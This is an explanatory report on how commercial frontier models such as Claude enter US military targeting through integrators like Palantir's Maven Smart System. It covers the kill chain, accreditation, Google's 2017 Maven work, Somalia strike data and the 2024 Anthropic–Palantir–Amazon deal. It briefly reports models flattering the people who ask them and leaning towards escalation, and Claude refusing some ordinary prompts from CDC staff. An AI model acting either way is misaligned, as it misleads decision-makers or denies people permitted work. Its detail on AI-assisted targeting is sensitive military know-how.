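# Defense integrators as the route from frontier AI models into weapons and targeting systems

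## How commercial AI models reach military systems

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The best-known American families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The labs that develop these models sell them mainly to businesses and the public, but since 2024 the models have also gone to the US military, often inside another company's product. A defense integrator is a company that builds other firms' technology into a system it sells to the armed forces. Palantir, whose data platform supports targeting, is the most prominent. Anduril makes drones and the software that links them to sensors and weapons, and Scale AI sells planning software. Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out the secure computing that many of these models run on.

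The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) can contract with a lab directly or receive the lab's model through an integrator deal, an agreement that puts the model inside an integrator's or cloud provider's product for military customers. Military operations are secret but many of these agreements are public, so outsiders who want to know where a model is heading tend to watch the agreements. An integrator deal may be a leading indicator of combat use, that is, an observable event that tends to come before it. Direct contracts are the obvious alternative indicator.

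### What a targeting system needs besides a model

A large language model learns from huge collections of text and code, and answers a written request by sampling new text from a probability distribution. As Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) explains, the same request made twice may therefore produce two different answers, and either may be false. Anthropic filed the complaint in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use. On its own, such a model cannot observe a battlefield, and has only the information in its training data and whatever a user or another program gives it.

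To use a commercial model on secret data, somebody has to run it where that data is held. The Pentagon sorts cloud computing into Impact Levels by the sensitivity of the data. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's network, sets out the scheme in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). Level 2 covers ordinary unclassified information, Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled but unclassified information, and Level 6 covers classified information up to secret. Anything above secret falls under separate rules. Officials often call that tier Impact Level 7, a term that Breaking Defense (2026) describes as only semi-official.

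A cloud provider needs a provisional authorization before it may host military work at a given level, and the Pentagon chief information officer's *Cloud Security Playbook Overview* (2024) instructs users to pick a cloud that holds one. The system built on that cloud also needs an authority to operate, which is a responsible official's decision that its security is good enough. Few models meet all these requirements, and *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the classified setting severely limits which models are available for targeting software. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, made the same point in 2026 when he explained why he could not simply switch on a few other models in place of Claude.

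The next obstacle for a lab that wants to sell its model directly for targeting is getting military data and connecting the model to it. Palantir's Maven Smart System (Maven) already combines military data and supports targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon programme in which Google was an early partner. CSIS reports that in 2024 the US command for the Middle East fed its version of Maven from 179 data sources. The platform also holds the positions of friendly forces and details such as an aircraft's distance and fuel. The lab would have to rebuild these connections for each military data format.

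Inside Maven, a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP) connects the language model to the rest of the system. One AIP tool lets users ask questions about documents they have uploaded. Another gives assistants access to an organisation's information and software. The lab's model can therefore be replaced in principle, and Palantir advertises AIP as working with many models, but replacing a model on a classified network takes work.

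The remaining requirement is a funded contract. An integrator that already has one can add a supplier much faster than the Pentagon can open a new competition, which explains much of the appeal of going through an integrator.

### Three routes into the Pentagon

One route is a direct contract between the lab and the Pentagon. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). A direct contract need not connect a model to weapons. Anthropic's required the company to identify possible uses with the Pentagon and eventually design a prototype. A direct contract also leaves open whether the government, an outside cloud provider, or the lab itself will host the model, though the lab can do so only if it has an authorised cloud. Google has one. Palmer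 (2025), a vice president of its public-sector business, announced Level 6 authorization for Google Distributed Cloud in May 2025. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a 2026 direct agreement specifically for classified environments.

A lab's usage policy, its rules on what customers may do with its models, is negotiable on this route. Anthropic gave government customers an addendum that allows analysis of lawfully collected foreign intelligence, which its civilian policy forbids, but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days, so that only the law and the Pentagon's own rules would set the limits.

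A lab's model can reach the Pentagon through an integrator, which holds the military contract and uses the lab as a supplier. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) traces how this arrangement worked in the early development of Maven. ECS Federal acted as integrator under an Army Research Laboratory contract and subcontracted to other firms, including Amazon, Microsoft and, at first, Palantir. It could add or drop companies in step with a 90-day development cycle. At least 21 software and AI companies took part, and some of Probasco's interviewees put the number as high as 70. The Pentagon's own contract announcement may not name the suppliers in such an arrangement, so outsiders often depend on the companies' press releases.

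The integrator arranges the hosting, commonly on another company's cloud. Maven runs on Amazon Web Services, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI. The lab's usage policy applies to soldiers indirectly, through its contract with the integrator. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, for example, require both the customer and the customer's users to follow the policy, although a lab and an integrator can privately agree on different terms. Claude entered classified military systems through integrators. Anthropic says it began partnering with national security contractors in 2024 and reached its first direct agreement with the Pentagon's AI office in 2025.

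A cloud provider can license an AI lab's model and offer it as one of its own services to the Pentagon or to an integrator. The provider then holds the contract with the customer and hosts the model. OpenAI's models were available this way well before OpenAI had its own classified agreement. Microsoft (2025) reported that DISA had cleared its Azure OpenAI service for Level 6 in February 2025, and that a top secret version had gained approval earlier that year.

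The cloud and integrator routes are often combined. *Supported LLMs*, Palantir's public list of models, lists most of the leading commercial models as available through Microsoft's Azure, Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex service, and one model may appear under several hosts. Grok 4.6, for instance, is available to government customers through Amazon. A model can therefore pass from lab to cloud provider to integrator to Pentagon, with a separate contract at each step.

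The lab's rules weaken a little along such a chain. Anthropic (2024) required customers who bought Claude through Google's cloud to obey its usage policy themselves, but only to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that their own users did. The same terms gave Anthropic figures on the volume of use but not its content. On a classified network a lab may see even less. Axios, in *Anthropic* (2026), reported that the company told a federal appeals court it has no visibility into its models, and no "kill switch", once the Pentagon deploys them. If that is right, a usage policy in a classified setting works as a contractual promise, and a breach becomes known only if somebody inside reports it. The Pentagon, however, concluded from the dispute that a supplier with views on sensitive operations was itself a risk to the supply chain.

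Official announcements do not always distinguish between these routes. In May 2026 the War Department listed agreements with eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies" for its classified networks. They included OpenAI, which makes models; Oracle, which runs a cloud; and NVIDIA, best known for chips.

### The targeting cycle, with one radar station

The targeting cycle is the series of steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American targeting doctrine, divides planned targeting into six phases, from the commander's objectives to combat assessment. For targets that turn up during operations, it uses a different sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Soldiers often call this the kill chain. Suppose an enemy unit has set up an air-defence radar on a hill.

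A drone or satellite photographs a hill among thousands of other places. An image-recognition model, trained to pick out particular kinds of object, marks a shape that resembles a radar antenna. Detecting objects in this way is Maven's oldest function. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over the imagery side of Maven in 2023, and its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes models that detect, identify and characterise objects in imagery and video. On a Maven screen, the detection appears in a yellow box. Claude does not perform this task, according to *AI in Iran*, an analysis by the defence research firm Forecast International.

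To identify the object, an analyst checks the box marking it and directs more sensors at the hill. Intercepted radar signals may show what it is, and the analyst also needs a position accurate enough for a weapon. A language model can help by searching old reports on the unit or summarising intercepts in another language. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, said such models can also look for patterns over time in thousands of image detections. For example, the radar might be one of four that move together every three days.

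Staff officers nominate the radar as a target and explain how its loss would serve the commander's objectives. They check it against the no-strike list, the law of war and the rules of engagement. A weapons specialist identifies a suitable munition, and software estimates the likely harm to nearby civilians. Maven also has an algorithm that ranks the aircraft or missile units available for the strike. These calculations do not require a language model, and much of the software behind them is older than Claude.

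Published accounts disagree about how far a language model's role extends at this stage. Forecast International says Claude coordinates other parts of Maven and does not directly recommend targets, but concedes that its account is partly speculative. Batir described language models that help analysts develop possible courses of action, which comes closer to advising on what to strike. A tool that drafts the case for striking a radar may look much the same on screen as one that puts the radar at the top of a target list, but the list has far more influence over which targets a commander considers.

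*Approved.* A lawyer advises, and a commander or someone with delegated authority decides.

To strike a target, an officer sends the order, through Maven if the unit uses it, and an aircrew or missile crew carries it out. This step does not require a language model. A missile may have its own guidance software, which is quite different from a language model.

In the assessment stage, new images show whether the radar's antenna is still standing. An image-recognition model can flag the damage, a language model can draft the report, and an analyst judges whether the strike worked or another is needed.

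### Decision support and weapon control

In the radar example, every model output goes to a person who can reject it. This is decision support, in which software informs or recommends and a person decides. Probasco classes Maven as a decision-support system, and the same label covers a program that only translates an intercepted message. In weapon control, the software's output steers, aims or fires the weapon without a separate human decision in between. A language model that turned an operator's spoken command into flight instructions for an armed drone would be weapon control, even if the operator had chosen the target.

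How much protection human review provides depends on what the reviewer has time to do. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions without loss of analytical rigour, but the exercise results it cites cover speed and staff numbers, not mistaken targets. Forecast International argues that when people cannot realistically check the steps between a suggestion and a strike, the system differs very little from a more automatic one. RUSI raises the milder concern that fast machines paired with slower humans may end up determining the decisions they were meant to support. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that users need training against automation bias, the habit of relying too heavily on a machine's answer.

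The worry is plausible, but it is about the quality of human review, which outsiders can rarely observe. They can more easily establish whether software or a person released the weapon, so that distinction is still useful for sorting cases.

### Six levels of use

News reports often say a model is "used by the military" but mean very different things by it. A six-level scale distinguishes these meanings.

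1. **Announced.** A company or the Pentagon has made an agreement public.
2. **Available on a military network.** Authorised users can reach the model on a system cleared for their data.
3. **Used for analysis or planning.** Staff use the model for real work, such as summarising intelligence or drafting plans, without a link to a live operation.
4. **Used in support of a live operation.** The model contributes to an operation under way or about to start, whatever the task.
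5. **Used to nominate or rank targets.** During a live operation, the model proposes targets or puts them in order.
6. **Used in the control of a weapon.** During a live operation, the model's output directs a weapon or the vehicle that carries it.

Combat use begins at level 4. This threshold is deliberately low, so it includes using a model to summarise intercepts for a raid, even if the model is never used on a target list. It excludes drone demonstrations on a test range, no matter how close the demonstrated system is to a weapon.

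The step from level 1 to level 2 is easy to overlook. After the May 2026 announcement, DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies were already authorized for classified networks or some were still working toward it. Palantir's public list of models does not resolve this, because its government columns stop at Level 5, which is below secret. Availability also does not show what a model is used for. Kahn expected much of the benefit of classified access to come from help with paperwork, such as forms and talking points. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the military used Claude for intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, among other things. His statement establishes level 3 and is compatible with level 4, but does not prove it.

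### How to test an indicator

An analyst can test whether integrator deals predict combat use by recording which models in a set had a deal and later checking which were used in combat. A deal followed by combat use is a hit, a deal with no later combat use is a false alarm, and combat use with no earlier deal is a miss. Lead time is the interval between the deal and the combat use. For outside observers, it starts on the day the deal became public, because they could not have used a secret deal as a warning. If a deal became public in March and the model supported a raid the following January, the lead time was ten months.

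A high share of combat-used models with earlier integrator deals does not show that deals predict combat use, because deals may be just as common among models that never see combat. In an invented example, 20 of 100 models are later used in combat, so the prior probability of combat use, before considering deals, is 20%. Of those 20 models, 60% had an integrator deal beforehand, compared with 30% of the other 80.

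| Invented figures | Later used in combat | Not used in combat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator deal beforehand | 12 (hits) | 24 (false alarms) | 36 |
| No integrator deal | 8 (misses) | 56 | 64 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

An observer who learns of a deal knows that the model is one of the 36 in the top row. Twelve of those went on to combat use, so the probability rises from 20% to 12/36, or 33%. This is Bayes' rule, which in full reads:

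(0.60 × 0.20) / (0.60 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.80) = 0.12 / 0.36 ≈ 0.33

The absence of a deal lowers the probability to 8/64, or 12.5%. But two out of three deals in this example are false alarms.

The same calculation can be done for direct contracts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of the models later used in combat had a direct contract first, and so did 60% of the rest. Direct contracts then precede more of the combat cases than integrator deals do, but learning of one raises the probability of combat use only from 20% to 25%, because so many other models have one too. The size of the increase depends on the ratio between the two percentages, which is 2 for the integrator deal and about 1.3 for the direct contract.

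Real cases are harder to score. A deal signed last month that hasn't yet been followed by combat use can't be counted as a false alarm, so the test needs a fixed waiting period. If combat use stays secret, the deal before it will look like a false alarm. Some labs have both kinds of agreement, as Anthropic did from 2025. Later combat use then counts as a hit for both indicators, and only their order and lead times distinguish them. There are also few frontier labs, so one case can change the results substantially. With five models known to have been used in combat, discovering one earlier deal would change the hit rate by 20 percentage points.

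## The Maven Smart System: from Google's 2017 work to Palantir's platform

Project Maven brought commercial AI into American targeting before AI labs had language models to sell. It began in 2017 as an experiment with drone video, and Google was one of its suppliers. Palantir later built the platform to which Claude was added in late 2024.

### An experiment with drone video

By the mid-2010s the US military was recording far more drone video than its analysts could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses a case in which five people watched drone feeds all day and still missed much of what the cameras recorded. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, also wrote *Project Maven* (2026), a history of the programme that draws on hundreds of interviews.

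Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel who ran Maven until late 2021, came up with the idea of handing the job to software. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, describes his earlier attempts to use software in war. In Afghanistan after the September 2001 attacks, Cukor worked with Google Earth, Microsoft Office and some military programs, and lists of al-Qaeda targets were kept in Excel. In 2011 he helped bring in Palantir's data platform, which gained 250 users in eight weeks. It showed that American forces had raided one location at least 20 times. Cukor therefore knew Palantir's product well years before Maven existed.

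To win support for his idea, a colleague paid a San Francisco startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work approved Project Maven in April 2017 and wanted it working in the field by the end of the year. Manson told The Wire China that Work's launch memo was very narrow, covering machine learning and computer vision (the recognition of objects in images) for drone video. Work's larger aim was to help the United States make decisions faster than China in a possible war between them.

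An image-recognition model of this kind learns from pictures in which people have marked the objects of interest. It can mark similar objects in new pictures but cannot answer questions or draft plans. Maven's early history is therefore good evidence of how contracts lead to combat use, but much weaker evidence of what a language model does once deployed.

### Google's contract through ECS Federal

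Google worked on Maven as a subcontractor. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes September 2017 emails from Aileen Black, a member of Google's defence sales team, who wrote, "The contract is not direct with Google but through a partner (ECS)." She put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would receive $15 million over 18 months, and expected spending on the programme to reach $250 million a year. The Pentagon was also speeding up Google's cloud security certification, which Black called "priceless".

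Other records fit her account. ITPro's *Amazon, Microsoft won $50m in military contracts after Google's Project Maven exit* describes ECS Federal as Google's partner and reseller for Maven. Tech Inquiry's *DNL DataFusion*, citing the Pentagon's inspector general, reports that ECS Federal received three of the four contracts that Maven issued between September 2018 and February 2020. Probasco also describes ECS Federal as the programme's integrator, with many firms beneath it.

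Formally, Google worked through an integrator, the staffing company ECS Federal, which makes this the earliest such case involving a company that now makes frontier models. In practice, Google's engineers dealt with the Pentagon directly, whereas Palantir's platform later stood between Anthropic and the military. In October 2017 the general overseeing Maven, Jack Shanahan, met 50 members of the Google team, and later that month a group from Google Cloud visited Beale Air Force Base to meet the analysts who would use its software. Google was also developing algorithms specifically for Maven, while Anthropic later supplied a general-purpose model.

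The arrangement hid Google's role from outsiders. Black noted that the contract barred press releases without both sides' consent, and that the Pentagon would not mention Google without the company's approval. The public learned of the work on 6 March 2018, when Gizmodo reported it. The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) followed. The Pentagon then withheld all 5,000 pages about Google's part as "critical infrastructure security information", according to The Intercept (2019). Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* cites a defence official's confirmation that the Pentagon later removed the public record of a $142 million Maven contract with ECS Federal. Anyone relying on official contract data would have missed Google's role at the time and might have trouble reconstructing it now.

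### The protest, and what Google left behind

In March 2018, Google said publicly that the software "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". The Intercept reported that the team's task was to help analysts interpret drone images so that the military could better target strikes against the Islamic State. Both descriptions can be true, because even if the software only draws a box around a truck, an analyst may use that information to decide what to bomb.

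Many employees did not accept the distinction. Several thousand signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", nearly a dozen resigned, and more than 700 academics wrote in support, according to The Intercept (2018). Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. On 1 June 2018 she announced that Google would not renew it, though work would continue until it ended in March 2019. Google also adopted principles that ruled out AI for weapons or surveillance. Google dropped that commitment less than seven years later, and in 2026 it agreed to let the military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the 2026 deal, Fortune (2026) reports, but management did not change course.

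Maven continued to use Google's technology after Google left the project. In an email obtained by The Intercept (2019), Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, told staff that an unnamed company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service. According to Kraus, the Maven team went on using Google's algorithms while another company maintained them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended its Maven work. Amazon and Microsoft received subcontracts under ECS Federal that do not mention Maven by name, although other subcontracts under the same deals do.

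This substitution was easy because the integrator, ECS Federal, kept the military contract. A lab's announcement that it is leaving such a programme is therefore weak evidence that the military has stopped using its work.

### First combat use and the lead time

Maven was already in use by the time Google's staff learned of the contract. US forces introduced its algorithms in Iraq, in Syria and at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson's reporting, cited in *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). The Pentagon said in 2017 that analysts had used Maven for drone strikes against the Islamic State at an undisclosed location in the Middle East, a little over six months after the programme's launch. This use is level 4 on the six-level scale, support of a live operation.

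Somalia is a less clear case. According to Kraus's account of Manson's book, special operators there at first saw no value in the software and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found it could sometimes pick out people and vehicles, and during one live raid an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Even then, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. In December 2017, Maven in Somalia had probably reached only level 2, availability on a military network.

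Maven was first used in combat in December 2017, about three months after Google's agreement in September. The algorithms used then very probably came from other suppliers, because Google had scheduled Air Force analysts to start testing its software in June 2018, according to its internal timeline. Google's own algorithms supported Maven in Afghanistan at some point before the contract ended in March 2019. If testing began on schedule, Google's technology took between 9 and 18 months to go from the agreement to use in Afghanistan.

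Outsiders first learned of Google's Maven deal on 6 March 2018, from journalists, because nobody had announced it. This was about three months after Maven was first used in combat, but 3 to 12 months before the likely combat use of Google's own algorithms.

In October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm. Maven's role became public only with Manson's book, more than six years later. According to Airwars, which records civilian harm, the first official statement about Maven's use in specific strikes came in 2024, when Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of the US command for the Middle East,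 said that computer vision had helped identify targets in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty in those strikes.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept jointly published Shabibi's analysis of American strikes in Somalia. It uses Airwars' records of alleged US strikes and the civilian deaths that followed to compare the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reproduces the counts, and the last row below is derived from them.

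| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19. The increase in strikes is consistent with Maven's purpose, which was to find more targets and speed up targeting, but also with a decision to bomb more.

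In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which The Intercept (2019) describes as lifting Obama-era restrictions on strikes. The older rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Lower-ranking commanders also gained the power to approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Because most of the "before" period falls under the stricter rules and the "after" period under the looser ones, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the rule change from that of the new software.

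The data also do not show which strikes involved Maven. Because the operators disconnected it at first, some of the 153 strikes presumably did not use it. Record-keeping may also affect the comparison. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the compiler changed during the "after" period. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* criticises Airwars for attributing other forces' strikes to the United States. That criticism concerns figures for 2023 but applies to any count that includes strikes the US has not acknowledged.

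Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. He calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. He concludes more narrowly that there is no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm. That conclusion stands, but the data could not have shown a reduction either. If Maven had made each strike somewhat safer while the new rules made strikes more dangerous, the totals could still have risen. A useful test would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules and against similar targets, but only the Pentagon has the records to do this. Palantir responded that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

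### Palantir builds the platform

Early users saw Maven's detections inside whatever program they already used to watch drone video. Cukor wanted a single digital map on which an officer could click a white dot, take its coordinates and use them for targeting. He had hoped Google would build this "Google Earth for war", but when it became clear that Google would not renew its contract, he called Palantir. Palantir needed the work because its Pentagon business had seemed to be winding down. It and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory were among the organisations that began developing a platform with Cukor in 2018. Palantir's prototype largely prevailed and became the Maven Smart System.

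In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing how the platform could directly help with targeting. The larger trial came after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, when soldiers from the corps joined an American targeting cell in Europe. The image-recognition models were at first poorly suited to snow and tanks. Staff gathered more satellite images and called Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms, some of which were retrained overnight on pictures of the Russian column heading for Kyiv.

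By May 2022 the corps was frequently sending Ukraine "points of interest", a name that avoided calling them targets. Each typically gave a time, an elevation and a slightly imprecise location. With Maven's help, the corps shared 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day. Maven was helping to nominate targets for another country's weapons, which puts image recognition at level 5 about two and a half years before Claude was added to Maven.

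### From data feed to damage assessment

At a Palantir conference in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described how the present system works, in a talk summarised in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Maven takes in radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications. Manson adds that openly available information can also enter once it has the right authorization. Because these sources come in different formats, the platform has to convert them into records with a common format for position and time before it can display them together. It also converts the locations of friendly forces, which come from several navigation systems.

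Image-recognition models search the pictures and mark possible objects. Their accuracy depends heavily on how closely the pictures resemble those they were trained on. Manson reports that the first generation scored below 30% in unfamiliar terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. The failures with snow in 2022 had the same cause, and a model can lose accuracy as conditions change.

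The marked objects then appear on a shared map, the "common operating picture", alongside the other feeds. An analyst can compare a detection with an intercepted signal from the same place without opening a second program. If the two match, the analyst can propose the object as a possible target.

Maven then helps match the target with a weapon. According to Stanley, it identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike and generates courses of action, which are alternative plans that include the direction of attack and the munition. An officer chooses among them by clicking on the screen. Stanley said the platform replaced "eight or nine systems" that commanders had consulted separately. By September 2026 the figure had become "six, eight, ten", according to Croxton (2026) in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. Much of the gain in speed probably comes from combining these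 systems, and would remain even if the image models had not improved.

Maven still counts as decision support, and a person has to approve the strike, but how much thought that involves varies. One officer told Manson of agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession ("Accept. Accept. Accept."), which suggests that the human decision may sometimes add little. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps during its work for Ukraine, agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system and expected that "all this stuff will become automated".

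After the strike, new images and reports go back into the platform. Klare writes that the system can review damage assessments and produce a new list of targets within minutes, which starts the next cycle.

### What a language model adds

All the steps so far can run without a language model, and until late 2024 they ran without Claude. A language model lets an officer type a question, such as which air-defence units have moved since yesterday, instead of setting filters on the map or asking a specialist. The model usually turns the question into a search that the platform can run, then writes an answer from the results. It can also summarize reports or draft a plan in military format. If the model misinterprets the question, its answer may look as well supported as a correct one.

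Palantir has demonstrated these functions publicly since 2023. The launch video for its Artificial Intelligence Platform, described by VICE, shows an operator responsible for eastern Europe receiving an alert about enemy equipment gathering near friendly forces. The operator asks a chatbot what the units might be, orders a drone to take a closer look, requests several plans of attack and organises the jamming of enemy communications. The scenario was fictional, and the demonstration used small open language models such as GPT-NeoX-20B. A separate image-recognition model found an enemy tank.

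In 2026 Wired examined further Palantir demonstrations and Pentagon records. According to NDTV's summary of the findings, the software alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity in radar or satellite imagery, who then asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot can also generate possible battlefield plans. These demonstrations match the AIP tools in Palantir's product documentation. They show what Palantir offers, but not which functions a military unit has switched on.

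The evidence of actual use is less specific. Stanley confirmed that Maven generated courses of action during the war with Iran, but in Klare's summary he does not attribute them to a language model, and older planning software could produce some of the same details. Manson has reported that Claude was used alongside Maven in that war. In her account, language models speed up the processes that lead to a decision but do not find targets through computer vision. Klare writes that commanders can use Claude and Maven together to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. That would be level 5, and it conflicts with Forecast International's view that Claude does not directly recommend targets. Klare names no official as a source for this claim, so Manson's more limited description is safer to rely on.

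Using a chatbot to order drones or jamming has only been demonstrated, as has having it propose whole plans of attack, though some commands are moving towards the latter. Manson says that the US is beginning to trial reasoning models to judge whether a plan will work, and mentions the Indo-Pacific command as a heavy user of AI. She also notes that models tend to agree with the person asking and that several studies have found they lean towards escalation, both of which are weaknesses that matter for such advice. One precaution is to have the model check its answer before displaying it, but how widely the military does this is unknown.

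### Users, contracts and permanent status

Maven grew slowly until 2024 and then very fast. In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a five-year contract worth $480 million. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reports that the contract would extend the system from a limited number of operators to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a field such as transport. Palantir also said it would integrate other firms' AI under the contract. The route for outside models was therefore public six months before Palantir and Anthropic announced their agreement.

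In 2025 the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to more than $1 billion. Maven had about 20,000 users that May. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and at over 100,000 by 22 September. Mazol linked the latest increase to the war with Iran. These figures include people who use Maven for any purpose, including logistics, so they do not measure how many work on targets or use a language model.

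In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of the fiscal year in September. A program of record has its own place in the Pentagon's long-term budget, which makes it much harder to cancel than an experiment. The new status also strengthens Palantir's position. Bateman, a former Pentagon adviser, worries that the company may become too central to hold to account, and could then raise its prices or stop improving the product.

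The Marine Corps expanded its Maven licences from 1 October 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. NATO acquired its own version from Palantir in the spring of 2025, and Poland signed a contract for Maven in November 2026, according to Adamowski (2026), in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*.

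## Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon: the 2024 agreement and the Venezuela raid

On 7 November 2024 Palantir announced an agreement with Anthropic and Amazon to offer Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies. According to the Wall Street Journal, the US military used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The raid is the first known combat use of a frontier model, which the military accessed through an integrator.

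### What each company supplied

In their joint press release, Anthropic and Palantir described a product with three suppliers. Anthropic provided models from its Claude 3 and 3.5 families. Palantir provided AIP and a hosting environment accredited for secret data (Impact Level 6). Amazon Web Services provided SageMaker, its service for running models, and the cloud underlying Palantir's environment.

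Anthropic could therefore reach secret data without building its own accredited system. Claude received authorization for the unclassified Levels 4 and 5 only in June 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. By then Claude had been available on Palantir's secret-level system for seven months.

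Claude had become accessible in AIP earlier in November, so the agreement reached level 2 on the six-level scale (availability on a military network) at about the time it became public. The companies did not name a customer, a contract or a price.

In the release, the companies said Claude would process large amounts of complex data, draw out insights, spot patterns and trends, and help review and prepare documents. They said it would also help officials make decisions in time-sensitive situations "while preserving their decision-making authorities". They did not mention targeting or weapons. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, came closest when he promised a "decision advantage" for customers' "most critical missions". His example was an American insurance company, where 78 AI agents had cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours.

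An outsider can infer little from the omission, because people do all of these tasks in the course of targeting. An analyst who reads old reports on a radar unit is reviewing documents, and a commander who has ten minutes to approve a strike is making a time-sensitive decision. The product was the better clue. Maven uses AIP for its language models, so anyone who knew Maven had reason to expect that Claude might end up supporting operations, even though the listed tasks sound like office work.

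### How Anthropic's rules reached military users

Anthropic's general usage policy forbids customers to use Claude to develop weapons or facilitate violence. It also restricts some kinds of surveillance, including "battlefield management applications", according to SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*. But at the time of the announcement, Anthropic's terms allowed government customers to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, identify covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warn of possible military activities, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic and Palantir bring AI model Claude to US defense sector*. Using Claude to warn that another country is preparing an attack is a military use, though a defensive one.

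By January 2026 the terms for the Pentagon's suppliers also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The terms always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Neither ban covers a model that proposes targets for an officer to approve, although the terms may have contained other limits that never became public.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon's "platform partners", the companies whose software carried Claude, agreed to the policy. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, also said the terms were in Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor". If a unit broke the terms, Anthropic would first have to complain to Palantir, which would then have to confront its own paying customer.

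A lab can also limit what users do by training the model to refuse some requests. These refusals apply wherever the model is used, even if the contract permits the request. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, used an ordinary commercial version of Claude that refused some of its staff's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to resolve the problem.

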